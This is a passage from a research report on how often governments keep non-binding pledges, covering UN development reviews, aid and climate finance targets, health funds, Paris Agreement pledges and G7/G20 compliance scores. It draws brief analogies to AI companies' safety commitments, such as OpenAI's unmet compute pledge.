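At the forum, a minister or senior official usually summarises the review and then takes questions, including from non-governmental organisations. In 2026, for example, someone asked Guinea-Bissau's representative about the protection of human rights defenders, the lack of monitoring of gender equality and the government's disregard of civil society. According to Jungcurt, the representative replied that the government works with vulnerable groups through a civil society platform and that everyone enjoys freedom of speech. Other governments are more candid. Switzerland's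 speakers said that their country was improving too slowly to meet its own 2030 targets.

Nobody officially checks whether a review is accurate. Before each session, governments send the UN a summary of their main messages, which it publishes "as received, with only purely editorial adjustments", according to a footnote in the United Nations' *Compilation of main messages for the 2024 voluntary national reviews* (2024). UN DESA surveys the reviews each year but does not grade them, and Elder notes that it scaled these surveys back considerably from 2023. The forum does not present outside assessments either. Researchers and civil society groups are left to do the checking, but they have no right to see a government's underlying records.

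Elder's explanation is that most governments prefer as little independent scrutiny as possible, and the 2026 session supports this. Paraguay's delegation stressed that follow-up and review is voluntary and that states produce their reviews as an exercise of their sovereign rights. In the session's closing declaration, ministers only encouraged countries to "consider strengthening follow-up" to the reviews. Forus, a network of civil society organisations, has gone further, calling for every country to submit at least two full reviews before 2030, with peer review and an honest account of where policies fell short.

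### Who reports, and how well

The reviews show that nearly all governments will report on themselves when nobody can make them. Governments had presented 437 reviews by July 2026, and the UN counts 190 countries and the European Union as having presented at least one. That total includes non-members, so it slightly overstates participation by UN members. Surasky (2024), in *Voluntary National Reviews*, found five states that had never submitted a review, and no country has reported for the first time since. About 97 percent of the UN's 193 members have therefore reported at least once. The United States is the main exception.

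The quality of the reviews is much less even. Only 19 of the 35 reviews in 2025 included a statistical annex, the part that lets outsiders check the claims against numbers, up from 15 of 36 in 2024. The number with data broken down by sex, age, region or another characteristic rose faster, from 18 to 26. Only 10 of the 2025 reviews mentioned any involvement by parliament, which in many countries is the body best placed to hold a government to its commitments.

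Governments can also choose which goals to write about. Suriname covered four goals in its first review and Malaysia covered nine in 2021, though both covered all 17 in 2025. The most obvious omission is budget information. Elder found that only two G20 countries, Argentina and South Africa, had published full budget information in their reviews, and that members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had included almost none. Without it, readers can't tell whether an announced programme has been funded. *Progressing National SDGs Implementation*, a civil society assessment of the 2022 reviews, found that most countries followed the majority of the UN guidelines but left gaps that made the reviews hard to compare.

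Some of the missing data reflects a lack of means, as the managerial school would expect. Micronesia has data for only 42 percent of its national indicators. The Gambia said it could not afford to extend its consultations to local communities. But a lack of means can't explain why G20 governments, which publish detailed budgets at home, leave the figures out of their reviews.

Much more data is now available. In 2016 the UN had data for about half of its indicators, and by March 2026 it had data for nearly all of them. Ghana reported on 66 indicators in 2019 and 105 in 2025. The reviews probably helped, because governments need data to present their progress in New York, but new technology and aid for statistics will have contributed too.

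### Whether reviewing leads to action

A review could still be useful without an outside check if governments used it to find and fix problems. Repeat reviews offer a way to test whether they do, since a second review should show what happened to the promises in the first.

Some countries do follow up on their earlier reviews. UN DESA reports that Ghana's 2025 review has a section on what happened to the recommendations in its 2019 and 2022 reviews, and that Bhutan's third review does much the same for its second. El Salvador's 2022 review found that the country needed a single national development strategy, and the government created one in 2023. In the Philippines, the 2022 review called for stronger monitoring, and officials then set up a tool to measure the pace of progress. Indonesia's audit board judged that recommendations from the 2021 review had significantly improved the country's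 policies and data.

It is hard to know how typical these cases are, because UN DESA chose them as illustrations. All 35 countries that reported in 2025 had an earlier review to answer, but UN DESA did not count how many had done so. The results it describes are also mostly strategies and monitoring tools, which are useful but much easier to produce than a lower maternal death rate, or even a larger health budget.

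Elder looked at the headings in one review from each of 23 G20 and ASEAN countries and found that all but Australia's had a section on challenges, next steps or similar. Many of the discussions were short and general. He recommends that later reviews check whether the government adopted the policies it had said it would consider. Nobody is currently responsible for pointing it out if a government lists the same challenge in three reviews in a row.

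The research literature does not fill the gap. Elder searched an academic database in February 2025 and found 45 studies of the reviews, but only one, on East Africa, looked at national strategies and policies. Biermann and colleagues found that governments learned from one another at the forum, but saw no robust evidence that this learning or the reporting had led them towards major change.

A convincing study would be difficult. Nearly all countries report, so comparing them with countries that don't is close to impossible. Comparing frequent with infrequent reporters has the selection problem that von Stein found with the IMF treaty, because governments keen on the goals probably report more often and would have acted more anyway. The most promising approach may be to use the timing of the reviews. Governments reported in different years, so a researcher could check whether new laws or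 spending became more common in the two or three years after a review. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

The record shows a wide gap between reporting and results. About 97 percent of UN members have submitted a review, while about 15 percent of the assessable targets are on track. These percentages measure different things, and the second would probably be low even if every government had tried hard. But a forecaster who expected governments to meet the targets because so many of them submitted reviews would have been badly wrong.

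The reporting rate is a better guide to whether other disclosure promises will be kept, such as an AI company's promise to publish a safety framework whose contents it chooses.

Good reporting does not guarantee lasting commitment. Argentina published full budget information in its 2020 review, which only one other G20 country had done. In 2025, according to IISD's summary of the SDSN report, Argentina and the United States were the only countries that consistently opposed UN resolutions linked to the 2030 Agenda.

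## Aid and climate finance pledges

Outsiders can more easily check whether a government kept a pledge of money than a promise to halve poverty. The donor controls its own budget, and anyone can compare what it paid with what it promised. Money also helps others keep their promises. Many of the poorest countries could not have met the health goals without help paying for vaccines and AIDS drugs.

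### The 0.7 percent target

In 1970 the UN called on rich countries to give at least 0.7 percent of their national income in aid. The deadline was first 1975 and later 2015, according to Devex's *UK opts to disconnect development from gross national income*. Only 15 countries have ever reached the target, according to Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers*.

Five of the 23 countries on the OECD's donor committee gave more than 0.7 percent of their national income in aid in 2010, according to the OECD's *Net Official Development Assistance in 2010* (2011). In 2025 only four of 34 did: Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark. The donors together gave $174.3 billion that year, or 0.26 percent of their combined income (OECD, *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025*, 2026). Meeting the target would have taken about $470 billion. The base rate for meeting it in 2025 is therefore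 12 percent, though the rate is probably higher among donors that adopted a national target, since some of the 34 never did.

Aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall, and the other donors together cut theirs by about 8 percent. A lack of money doesn't explain the fall well, since GDP grew by 1.7 percent that year. Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*, cite a projected fall of another 6.9 percent in 2026. The four donors above the 0.7 percent target all raised their aid in 2025, but the chair of the OECD's donor committee expects Sweden to drop below it in 2028, for the first time since 1974, according to Global Bar Magazine's *OECD-DAC* (2026).

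Donors also have some discretion over what they count as aid. They may include the cost of hosting refugees at home, which came to $23 billion in 2025, or 13 percent of total aid. Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, reports in *Management of the official development assistance spending target 2021-25* (2026) that this spending sharply reduced the British aid left for use overseas.

### Whether a law helped

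Britain first reached 0.7 percent in 2013 and then wrote the target into law. The UK Parliament's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* (2015) made it a minister's duty to meet the target every year. If the government missed it, the minister had to explain why in a statement to Parliament. The Act made this statement the only means of accountability and stated that a shortfall would not make any government action unlawful.

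The law did not keep aid at 0.7 percent once political support for the target weakened. *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target* (Fox, 2025) describes how ministers announced in November 2020 a temporary cut to 0.5 percent and suggested that they would need to change the law, but decided by March 2021 that they did not. That July the House of Commons approved, by a majority of 35, a motion with no legal force that set two economic tests for restoring the target. In 2025 a new government announced a further cut, to 0.3 percent by 2027, to pay for defence.

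Even the UK's 0.3 percent aid target is no longer firm. In a written answer of November 2026, a minister explained that the government now sets aid budgets in cash and will not automatically adjust them when national income changes (UK Parliament, *Development Aid*, 2026). Mitchell and Mannering calculate in *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* that aid will fall £412 million short of the target in 2027.

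France also fell short of its aid target. A 2021 law set a target of 0.7 percent of gross national income by 2025, but aid peaked at 0.56 percent in 2022, and the government postponed the deadline to 2030. Focus 2030's *2027 Budget Bill* suggests that aid could be about 0.38 percent in 2026. Under the law, the main aid budget should have reached €6.40 billion in 2025, but the French Senate reported that it was €4.37 billion.

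France had also earmarked revenue from taxes on air tickets and financial transactions for aid. The government abolished the fund that received this money and moved the proceeds into the general budget, according to Focus 2030's *France’s draft 2026 Finance Bill*. Aid money in a dedicated budget line is probably harder to divert than money promised only in general terms, because the government has to close the line openly, but that protection did not last in France.

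Both laws may have delayed cuts or made them more embarrassing. Britain met its target from 2015 to 2020, but it had already reached that target before it passed its law, so those years are weak evidence that the law raised aid.

### The Gleneagles promise

In 2005 the leaders of the Group of Eight (G8), a club of large economies, met at Gleneagles in Scotland. According to the chairman's summary, quoted in the G8 Research Group's *Interim Compliance Report* (2006), aid to developing countries would rise by around $50 billion a year by 2010, and at least $25 billion of the increase would go to Africa.

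Aid rose by about $30 billion, and Africa got $11 billion of the $25 billion it was promised. Mungcal (2011), in *Donors Missed 2010 Aid Targets*, reports that the OECD put the overall shortfall at at least $19 billion and attributed just over $1 billion of it to the recession. The rest came from donors that had not kept their commitments.

A leaked draft of the G8's own accountability report put the increase in aid at $49 billion, $1 billion short of the promise. Mungcal (2011) explains in *G8 Accused of Glossing Over Failure to Meet Aid Commitments* that the draft ignored inflation, so it counted higher prices as extra aid. By the draft's figures, the G8 delivered 98 percent of the promised increase, compared with about 60 percent in the outside count.

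The campaign group ONE found that the United States, Canada and Britain had done well on aid to Africa, and blamed Italy, France and Germany for most of the shortfall. But in 2010 the United States gave 0.21 percent of its national income in aid and Canada 0.33 percent, while France gave 0.50 percent and Germany 0.38 percent. So some donors that broke their promises gave a larger share of their income than some that kept them. Downs and colleagues had warned of this problem, arguing that compliance is not very informative without a measure of depth.

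The effect of the promise was smaller than its 60 percent score suggests. Oxfam's *Gleneagles* (2005), written weeks after the summit and before anyone knew the outcome, estimated a baseline in which existing commitments and trends would bring aid to 0.31 percent of donors' income by 2010. It estimated that the summit's promise would raise this to 0.36 percent. The actual figure was 0.32 percent. By that measure donors delivered about a fifth of the new money, although rounding makes the fraction very approximate. The effect was larger if donors would otherwise have cut aid in the recession. Part of the baseline also came from earlier pledges, which may have had their own effects.

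### The $100 billion climate promise

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The total for 2020 was about $83 billion. *Rich countries meet climate aid goal* (Weise, 2026) reports that the annual total first passed the goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion, and reached $136.7 billion in 2024. Governments had by then extended the goal to 2025, and the OECD says figures for that year will not be available before 2027.

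A forecaster could score this as a failure, because donors missed the deadline, or as a success two years late. The score also depends on what counts as climate finance. The 2024 total includes $101.6 billion of public money and $30.5 billion of private investment that public institutions helped attract, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The public money alone would have met the goal that year, but most of it was loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*.

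The climate total includes loans at face value, while official aid statistics count only the part that amounts to a gift. If a government lends $100 million on terms that are worth a $30 million gift to the borrower, the loan adds $100 million to climate finance but only $30 million to aid.

Campaigners dispute how much donors achieved by meeting the $100 billion climate finance goal. Climate Action Network International's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) accepts only that donors "technically" exceeded it. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* attributes the growth to private finance and development banks rather than to governments' direct funding. The 2009 agreement did allow private money, so these objections bear more on the promise's value than on whether donors eventually kept it. They still matter a good deal to low-income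 countries, which received $9.6 billion in 2024, down from $11.1 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

Governments have since set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. They again agreed on the amount before deciding how to track it, and the first official progress assessment is due in 2028.

### Money with conditions

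The Global Fund, which opened in 2002, is one of three large health programmes that have tied money to plans and results. It pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A country proposes a programme with numerical targets, independent agents check the reported results, and the fund can reduce or stop later payments. Its published totals of lives saved cover the national programmes it supports, including the parts that others pay for, so they do not isolate the fund's own effect.

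Gavi helps the poorest countries buy vaccines and run immunisation services, and it reviews their applications before paying. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared 51 eligible countries with 37 that were never eligible. The study estimated that Gavi raised coverage of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine by 12 percentage points, from about 71 percent, and prevented about 12 deaths of children under five per 1,000 births. With more control variables, the estimated gain in coverage fell to about 7 points.

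An earlier study found mostly no significant effect, but it compared only countries just above and just below Gavi's income limit. Both results could be right, because a country close to the limit may be able to pay for vaccines without help, while a much poorer one cannot. The earlier study also compared few countries, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Paying for results gave countries an incentive to overstate them. Gavi's early grants included about $20 for each additional child that a country reported vaccinating. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) found that household surveys supported only about half of the reported increase, so countries' own records were not a reliable check.

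The third programme is PEPFAR, the United States' global AIDS programme, which committed about $70 billion between 2004 and 2018. In about 30 countries, mostly those with severe epidemics, it required an annual plan, monitored performance and negotiated the budget each year. Gaumer, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the president’s emergency plan for AIDS relief*, compared 90 recipients with 67 countries that received little or nothing. They calculated

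effect = (recipients after 2004 − recipients before) − (others after 2004 − others before),

which removes any change that both groups shared. They estimated that PEPFAR cut deaths from all causes by 10 to 21 percent. The table divides the recipients into three groups of 30 by spending. It also shows what PEPFAR spent per person over the fifteen years, calculated from each group's total spending and its population in 2018.

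| Recipients | Spending per person, 2004–2018 | Estimated fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Highest spending | $43 | 17–27% |
| Middle | $2.60 | 7–21% |
| Lowest spending | $0.22 | 6–14% |

The bottom row gives reason to doubt the method. Hardly any programme could cut total deaths by 6 percent or more for 22 cents a person, so the comparison probably reflects other differences between the countries. For instance, the comparison countries had lower birth rates, and an ageing population has more deaths per 1,000 people even if its health care is good. Subtracting the lowest group's estimate from the highest group's, as a crude correction, leaves 1.5 to 2.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 people. That is 12 to 17 percent of the highest group's death rate in 2004, which is still a very large effect.

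Countries that had to submit annual plans did better than other recipients, with falls of 15 to 25 percent compared with 7 to 19 percent. But those countries also received 97 percent of the money, and Gaumer and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the planning requirement from that of the funding.

A newer estimate is much harder to believe. In *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*, Crown, Stenoien and colleagues (2026) credit the programme with averting 84.6 million deaths by 2022, compared with the usual figure of 26 million for HIV alone. Their total includes more than seven million in 2022, but AIDS killed about two million people worldwide in its worst year. For their estimate to be right, PEPFAR would have had to prevent very many deaths from other causes. Two earlier teams had disagreed about whether the programme reduced adult deaths, and a replication,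 *The President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality*, cautiously supported the team that found a reduction.

### The goal or the money?

Goals that attracted large dedicated funds, such as child survival and AIDS treatment, mostly advanced faster than others, such as sanitation. But donors also preferred problems with a proven product, like a vaccine or a pill. Sanitation needs sewers and a utility to maintain them, so it might have lagged even with equal funding. It is also unclear whether money always helped, given what Bisbee and colleagues found about aid for primary schools.

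The timing suggests that more of the direct credit belongs to the funding than to the goals. Gavi began work months before governments adopted the Millennium Declaration, and governments added the AIDS treatment target only after the Global Fund and PEPFAR had started. The goals can't have created those programmes, but they may have helped sustain their funding. Jaupart and colleagues think the goals' focus on particular themes was one reason donors turned to specialised funds. However, the donors' support was also a non-binding pledge, and Crown and colleagues report that a US review of foreign aid has paused or ended many PEPFAR services.

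Unlike the aid pledges, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a binding treaty, and it also provides funding. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. It also supports the national offices that collect the data many of these countries at first failed to report. For many projects, the fund releases each instalment only after the cuts have been verified. Reporting is now nearly universal, and countries have phased out almost all the controlled chemicals. The fund was not the only cause, since the treaty also restricts trade with non-members and industry developed substitutes. Still, the case shows that money can help when a party is willing to keep a promise but lacks the means.

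### What counts as funding for AI safety

The largest AI companies rarely lack the means to carry out their safety commitments, so funding matters mainly as a sign that they have put resources behind a promised practice. This funding would pay for safety staff, computing power for testing, and outside evaluators.

Pledges of safety staff or computing power need definitions. A company could count engineers who make its product more obedient as safety staff, much as donors count the cost of hosting refugees at home as aid. A share of computing power also means little without a date. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of future AI systems 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, like Britain's cash budgets, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the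 team, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised amount.

Paying evaluators carries a different risk, because a company can decline to rehire one that reports bad news. Pooling the money makes evaluators less dependent on any one company. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropies, announced an AI Safety Fund for outside research, with initial funding of just over $10 million.

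## National climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but the pledges governments make under it are non-binding. Each party must submit a climate pledge, officially called a nationally determined contribution, and report on its progress. Each party decides what to promise. It must take some steps towards its target, but it breaks no law if it misses the target.

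Before the Paris Agreement, the Kyoto Protocol set legally binding limits on emissions, mainly for rich countries. According to the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, a country that missed its target for 2008–2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty, and lost access to emissions trading until it did. Canada was far above its limit and left the protocol before the penalty could apply. The United States never ratified it.

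### The five-year cycle

Governments submit a new pledge every five years. Each pledge should go further than the last, but only pressure from other governments enforces this rule. The pledges are hard to compare because some limit total emissions, while others limit emissions per unit of economic output or promise a cut from a forecast. For example, a country that promises to cut emissions per unit of output can keep its promise while its total emissions rise.

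Every two years, governments also submit a transparency report on their emissions and progress. Outside experts then review it, whereas nobody officially checks the voluntary national reviews on the development goals. The experts can point out missing data and check progress against the pledge, but the rules don't let them judge whether the pledge was ambitious enough. Other governments then question the reporting government in an open session.

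The global stocktake, also held every five years, assesses the parties' collective progress and doesn't grade individual countries. The first one, in 2023, found that countries were doing too little and called on them to move away from fossil fuels. Governments have struggled to build on it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without a main agreement. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries had rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

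The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee but requires it to be non-punitive. If a party doesn't submit a pledge or a report, the committee can open a case, offer help and publish its findings. It has no power over a government that submits everything on time and then misses its emissions target. Governments show little sign of wanting tougher rules. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) lists requests in Antalya for a text that was non-punitive and non-prescriptive and had no top-down targets.

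### Who submitted, and when

The latest pledges were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen parties met that deadline. The UN then gave governments until September. Fewer than a third had submitted by then, according to Business Today's *UN Emissions Gap Report warns world still on course* (2025). The later figures in the table come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the Antalya conference. The percentages are shares of the agreement's 194 current parties.

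| Step | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New pledge by February 2025 | about 12 | about 6% |
| New pledge by September 2025 | under a third | under 33% |
| New pledge by 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% |
| First transparency report (due by the end of 2024) submitted by November 2026 | 140 | 72% |
| Expert review of the report | 112 | 58% |
| Questions from other governments | 80 | 41% |

The follow-through rate on the new pledges is about 6 percent by a strict count and 86 percent by a lenient one. The poorest countries and small island states can submit their transparency reports whenever they choose, so the submission rate among governments with a fixed deadline was probably higher than 72 percent.

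The conference may have prompted some late submissions. An earlier UNFCCC draft put the number of new pledges at 163 on 9 November, and four more arrived in the next nine days. AI companies may also publish promised documents late, so a forecast about their disclosure promises needs to specify a date.

### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges each year with the cuts needed to meet the agreement's temperature goals, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table shows the cuts from that level, as reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

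| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If governments keep their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

UNEP puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 billion tonnes for the 1.5°C path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C. It now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C for a time, and it measures the 1.5°C gap against a path that later brings temperatures back down. Measured against the old path, that gap would have been 25 billion tonnes, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary.

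The gap between pledges and current policies is much smaller. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C and 2.6°C, respectively.

This could mean that governments are following through well, or that their pledges are easy to meet. Business Today reports that some of the new pledges were weaker than existing policies, so those governments can keep them without doing anything new.

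Governments' long-term targets are more ambitious. If governments also meet the binding ones, such as reaching net zero emissions by mid-century, Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming falls from 2.6°C to 2.1°C. Most of the leaders who set those targets will leave office long before anyone can check whether they were met.

No good base rate exists yet for how often countries meet their pledges, since many of the first pledges run until 2030. Kornek (2026), in *Measuring compliance*, instead uses text analysis and AI to compare countries' targets with their laws and policies. In her preliminary results, China scores 0.33 out of 1 on a strict definition of compliance and 0.84 on a broad one.

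### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, but waiting periods in the treaty delayed it until November 2020. President Biden rejoined about three months later. In December 2024 his administration submitted a new pledge for 2035. A month later Trump ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026.

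UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, while Climate Action Tracker estimated 0.06–0.07°C. Another UN report, from October 2026, found that the remaining pledges would cut emissions by only 6 percent by 2035. Limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 percent from 2019 levels. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* notes that the 6 percent figure was well below the previous year's estimate, which still counted the United States. None of these figures accounts for any effect the withdrawal may have on other governments' willingness to act.

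### How much credit the agreement deserves

The UNFCCC draft says that the agreement "is working" and cites a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C before 2015 to about 2.6°C now. The 4°C figure comes from "some projections", which makes it a convenient starting point. Some of the improvement also comes from updated methods, which account for a third of the roughly 0.3°C fall in projected warming between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

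Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes, over 5 billion more than they were. This before-and-after comparison, the method Cha used for the Millennium Development Goals, attributes the whole difference to the agreement, including the effects of anything else that changed around 2015.

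One of those changes was in China's coal use. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, an advocacy page critical of pledge-and-review, points out that China accounted for 89 percent of the growth in world coal use from 1990 to 2011. By 2014 its coal use had almost stopped growing, largely because of smog. On this account, forecasters had assumed the boom would continue, and China's pledge reflected a slowdown that had already begun. China's coal use later rose again, so this can't be the whole explanation.

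Solar and wind power also grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Subsidies and Chinese factories were already making solar panels cheaper before 2015, though the agreement may have helped. Political scientist David Victor argues in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility* that when investors believe governments' pledges, they put money into new technologies, which then get cheaper and make it easier for governments to promise more.

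There is some evidence of wider policy change. Framework climate laws, which set a country's overall approach to emissions, have more than tripled since 2015, according to a think-tank count reported by Little Bunker (2025). But the count can't show that the Paris Agreement caused the increase.

To estimate the Paris Agreement's effect, the OECD asked experts to imagine a world without it. It received 70 responses from government experts and 178 from others. Government experts' average agreement that cutting emissions was a national priority rose from about 66 percent for 2015 to 84 percent for 2024. For the imagined world, it stayed between 50 and 60 percent through 2040. The experts thought the agreement's main contribution in its first decade had been to stop political attention from declining, rather than to raise ambition.

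That effect is plausible, and a before-and-after comparison could easily miss it. But many of the people surveyed work on climate policy and have reasons to think the agreement matters, so the survey is better evidence of what they believe than of what would have happened without the agreement.

### Testing pledge-and-review in a laboratory

Unlike the historical record, an experiment can include a group that has no review. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group.

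Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of 100, everyone lost €20. Above 50, the probability of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips. If Q is the number of chips the group contributed, the probability was

P = (100 − Q) / 50 for Q above 50.

An extra red chip above the threshold cost its owner €1. It earned her €0.05 directly and cut her expected loss by €0.40 (one-fiftieth of €20), so she got back only €0.45. But each of the five players gained €0.45, for a group gain of €2.25. The game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma. A student who started with an extra €19 ended with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

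The students first chose a group target, then made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. The targets and pledges were non-binding, and everyone could see what the others had done. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

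Review raised ambitions more than contributions. When students knew there would be a review after the pledges or at the end, they proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than the average of 79 without review. Pledges also rose, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Contributions hardly changed when the review came after the pledges or halfway through. They were 19 percent higher with a review at the end, but this difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. In all four versions, average contributions were below average pledges, which were below the targets.

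Barrett and Dannenberg call the effect on contributions relatively small, but the 19 percent increase would have mattered to the players because it reduced their average risk of losing €20 from 84 to 62 percent. Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Low pledges predicted behaviour better than high ones. With one exception, students who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. A few uncooperative players could also ruin a group's results, because others cut their contributions when they saw those players holding back. The eleven most successful groups had only one player between them who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six least successful groups averaged 1.66 such players each.

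In the final review, the students also rated themselves better than the rest of their group rated them, with averages of 2.4 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). This is a reason to be suspicious of self-reports, even when people gain nothing by lying.

Review could be more effective among governments than among these students, because governments deal with one another for decades and voters and investors may punish them for breaking a promise. But it could also be less effective, because governments have to compare pledges that use different units and starting points, while the students could see exactly what everyone gave, in identical chips.

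### Which pledges experts believe

Victor also worked with Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg, who had co-designed the chip experiment, to survey more than 800 diplomats and scientists who work on climate policy. They published the results in 2022, and UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* summarises the survey. Respondents rated how ambitious each pledge was given the country's economic strength, and how confident they were that the government would keep it.

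Experts rated Europe's pledges as both the most ambitious and the most credible. China came second for credibility, followed by Australia, South Africa and India. The United States and Brazil came last. The quality of a country's government institutions was the best predictor of credibility, while the expected damage from climate change and the size of the fossil fuel industry explained little. China scored well partly because they thought its pledge was less demanding and its administration could carry it out.

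Experts in the survey rated the boldest pledges the most credible, which seems to contradict the argument that only shallow promises last. But when Victor's team used a separate measure of ambition, based on what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, more ambitious pledges were less credible. The first result may also partly reflect respondents' general opinion of a government, since someone who admires it may rate it highly on both ambition and credibility.

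The ratings also depended on who was in power. In Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, Lumkowsky said the United States did badly partly because the survey took place in 2020, under Trump. The country's later withdrawal suggests the experts were right to worry about more than one administration. Diplomats were generally more confident than scientists that their own countries would keep their pledges. They may have known more about their governments' plans, or they may have been rating their own countries generously, as the students did with themselves.

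### Pledges with conditions

Survey respondents rated poorer countries relatively high for credibility. A comment quoted in Tsinghua University's *Editor's notes* suggests that this reflected optimism about climate finance. Many of these countries promise one emissions cut unconditionally and a deeper one if rich countries provide money or technology. These conditions probably explain much of the range in UNEP's estimate that the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. If they explain all of it, more than 2 billion tonnes of yearly cuts depend on support from rich countries.

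Rich countries had made conditional pledges before Paris. The European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, and offered 30 percent if other countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, though its emissions fell by about 30 percent, partly because of the pandemic. Australia promised a cut of 5 percent from 2000 levels, and up to 25 percent if others did enough. In 2014 its Climate Change Authority advised that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met, but the government kept the lower target.

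In both cases, the party that made the promise also decided whether its condition had been met. The same problem could arise with AI companies' promises to pause if their competitors do.

Donors and poorer countries can blame each other over climate finance. Poorer countries can say they didn't get enough money to make the deeper cuts, especially since donors reached the $100 billion goal two years late. But donors had also set a condition, promising the money "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". An Antalya draft said work remained on both. No official body decides when a country has received enough support for its conditional pledge to take effect, so a government can miss the deeper target without clearly breaking its promise.

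## G7 and G20 promises, scorecards and peer review

Governments also make hundreds of non-binding promises at the yearly summits of the G7 (the G8 without Russia) and the G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Research groups at the University of Toronto have scored a selection of the G7's promises since 1996 and of the G20's since 2008. Rapson and Kirton (2024) had nearly 14,000 individual scores available for *AI for Global Governance*, far more than anyone has for AI companies.

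### How the scoring works

Analysts first break the leaders' statements into separate commitments. They can't check them all, so they choose a few that cover the main themes of the summit. They then search public sources for what each member did before the next summit, and give it +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. If S is the average score, the groups convert it into a percentage with

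P = 50 × (S + 1).

At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, for example, G7 leaders promised to develop a roadmap for a critical minerals market based on common standards. Five of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored 0 and three scored −1, so S was −3/8, or −0.375, and P was 31 percent. None of the members fully kept the promise, but a reader could easily take the 31 percent to mean that about a third of them did.

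The table shows results for two recent summits. The G7 figures come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), and the G20 figures come from the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). The middle three rows are counts of the individual scores in those reports.

| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
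|---|---|---|
| Commitments scored | 20 of 148 | 13 of 174 |
| Full compliance | 66% | 50% |
| Partial compliance | 28% | 41% |
| Failure | 6% | 9% |
| Published average | 80% | 70% |

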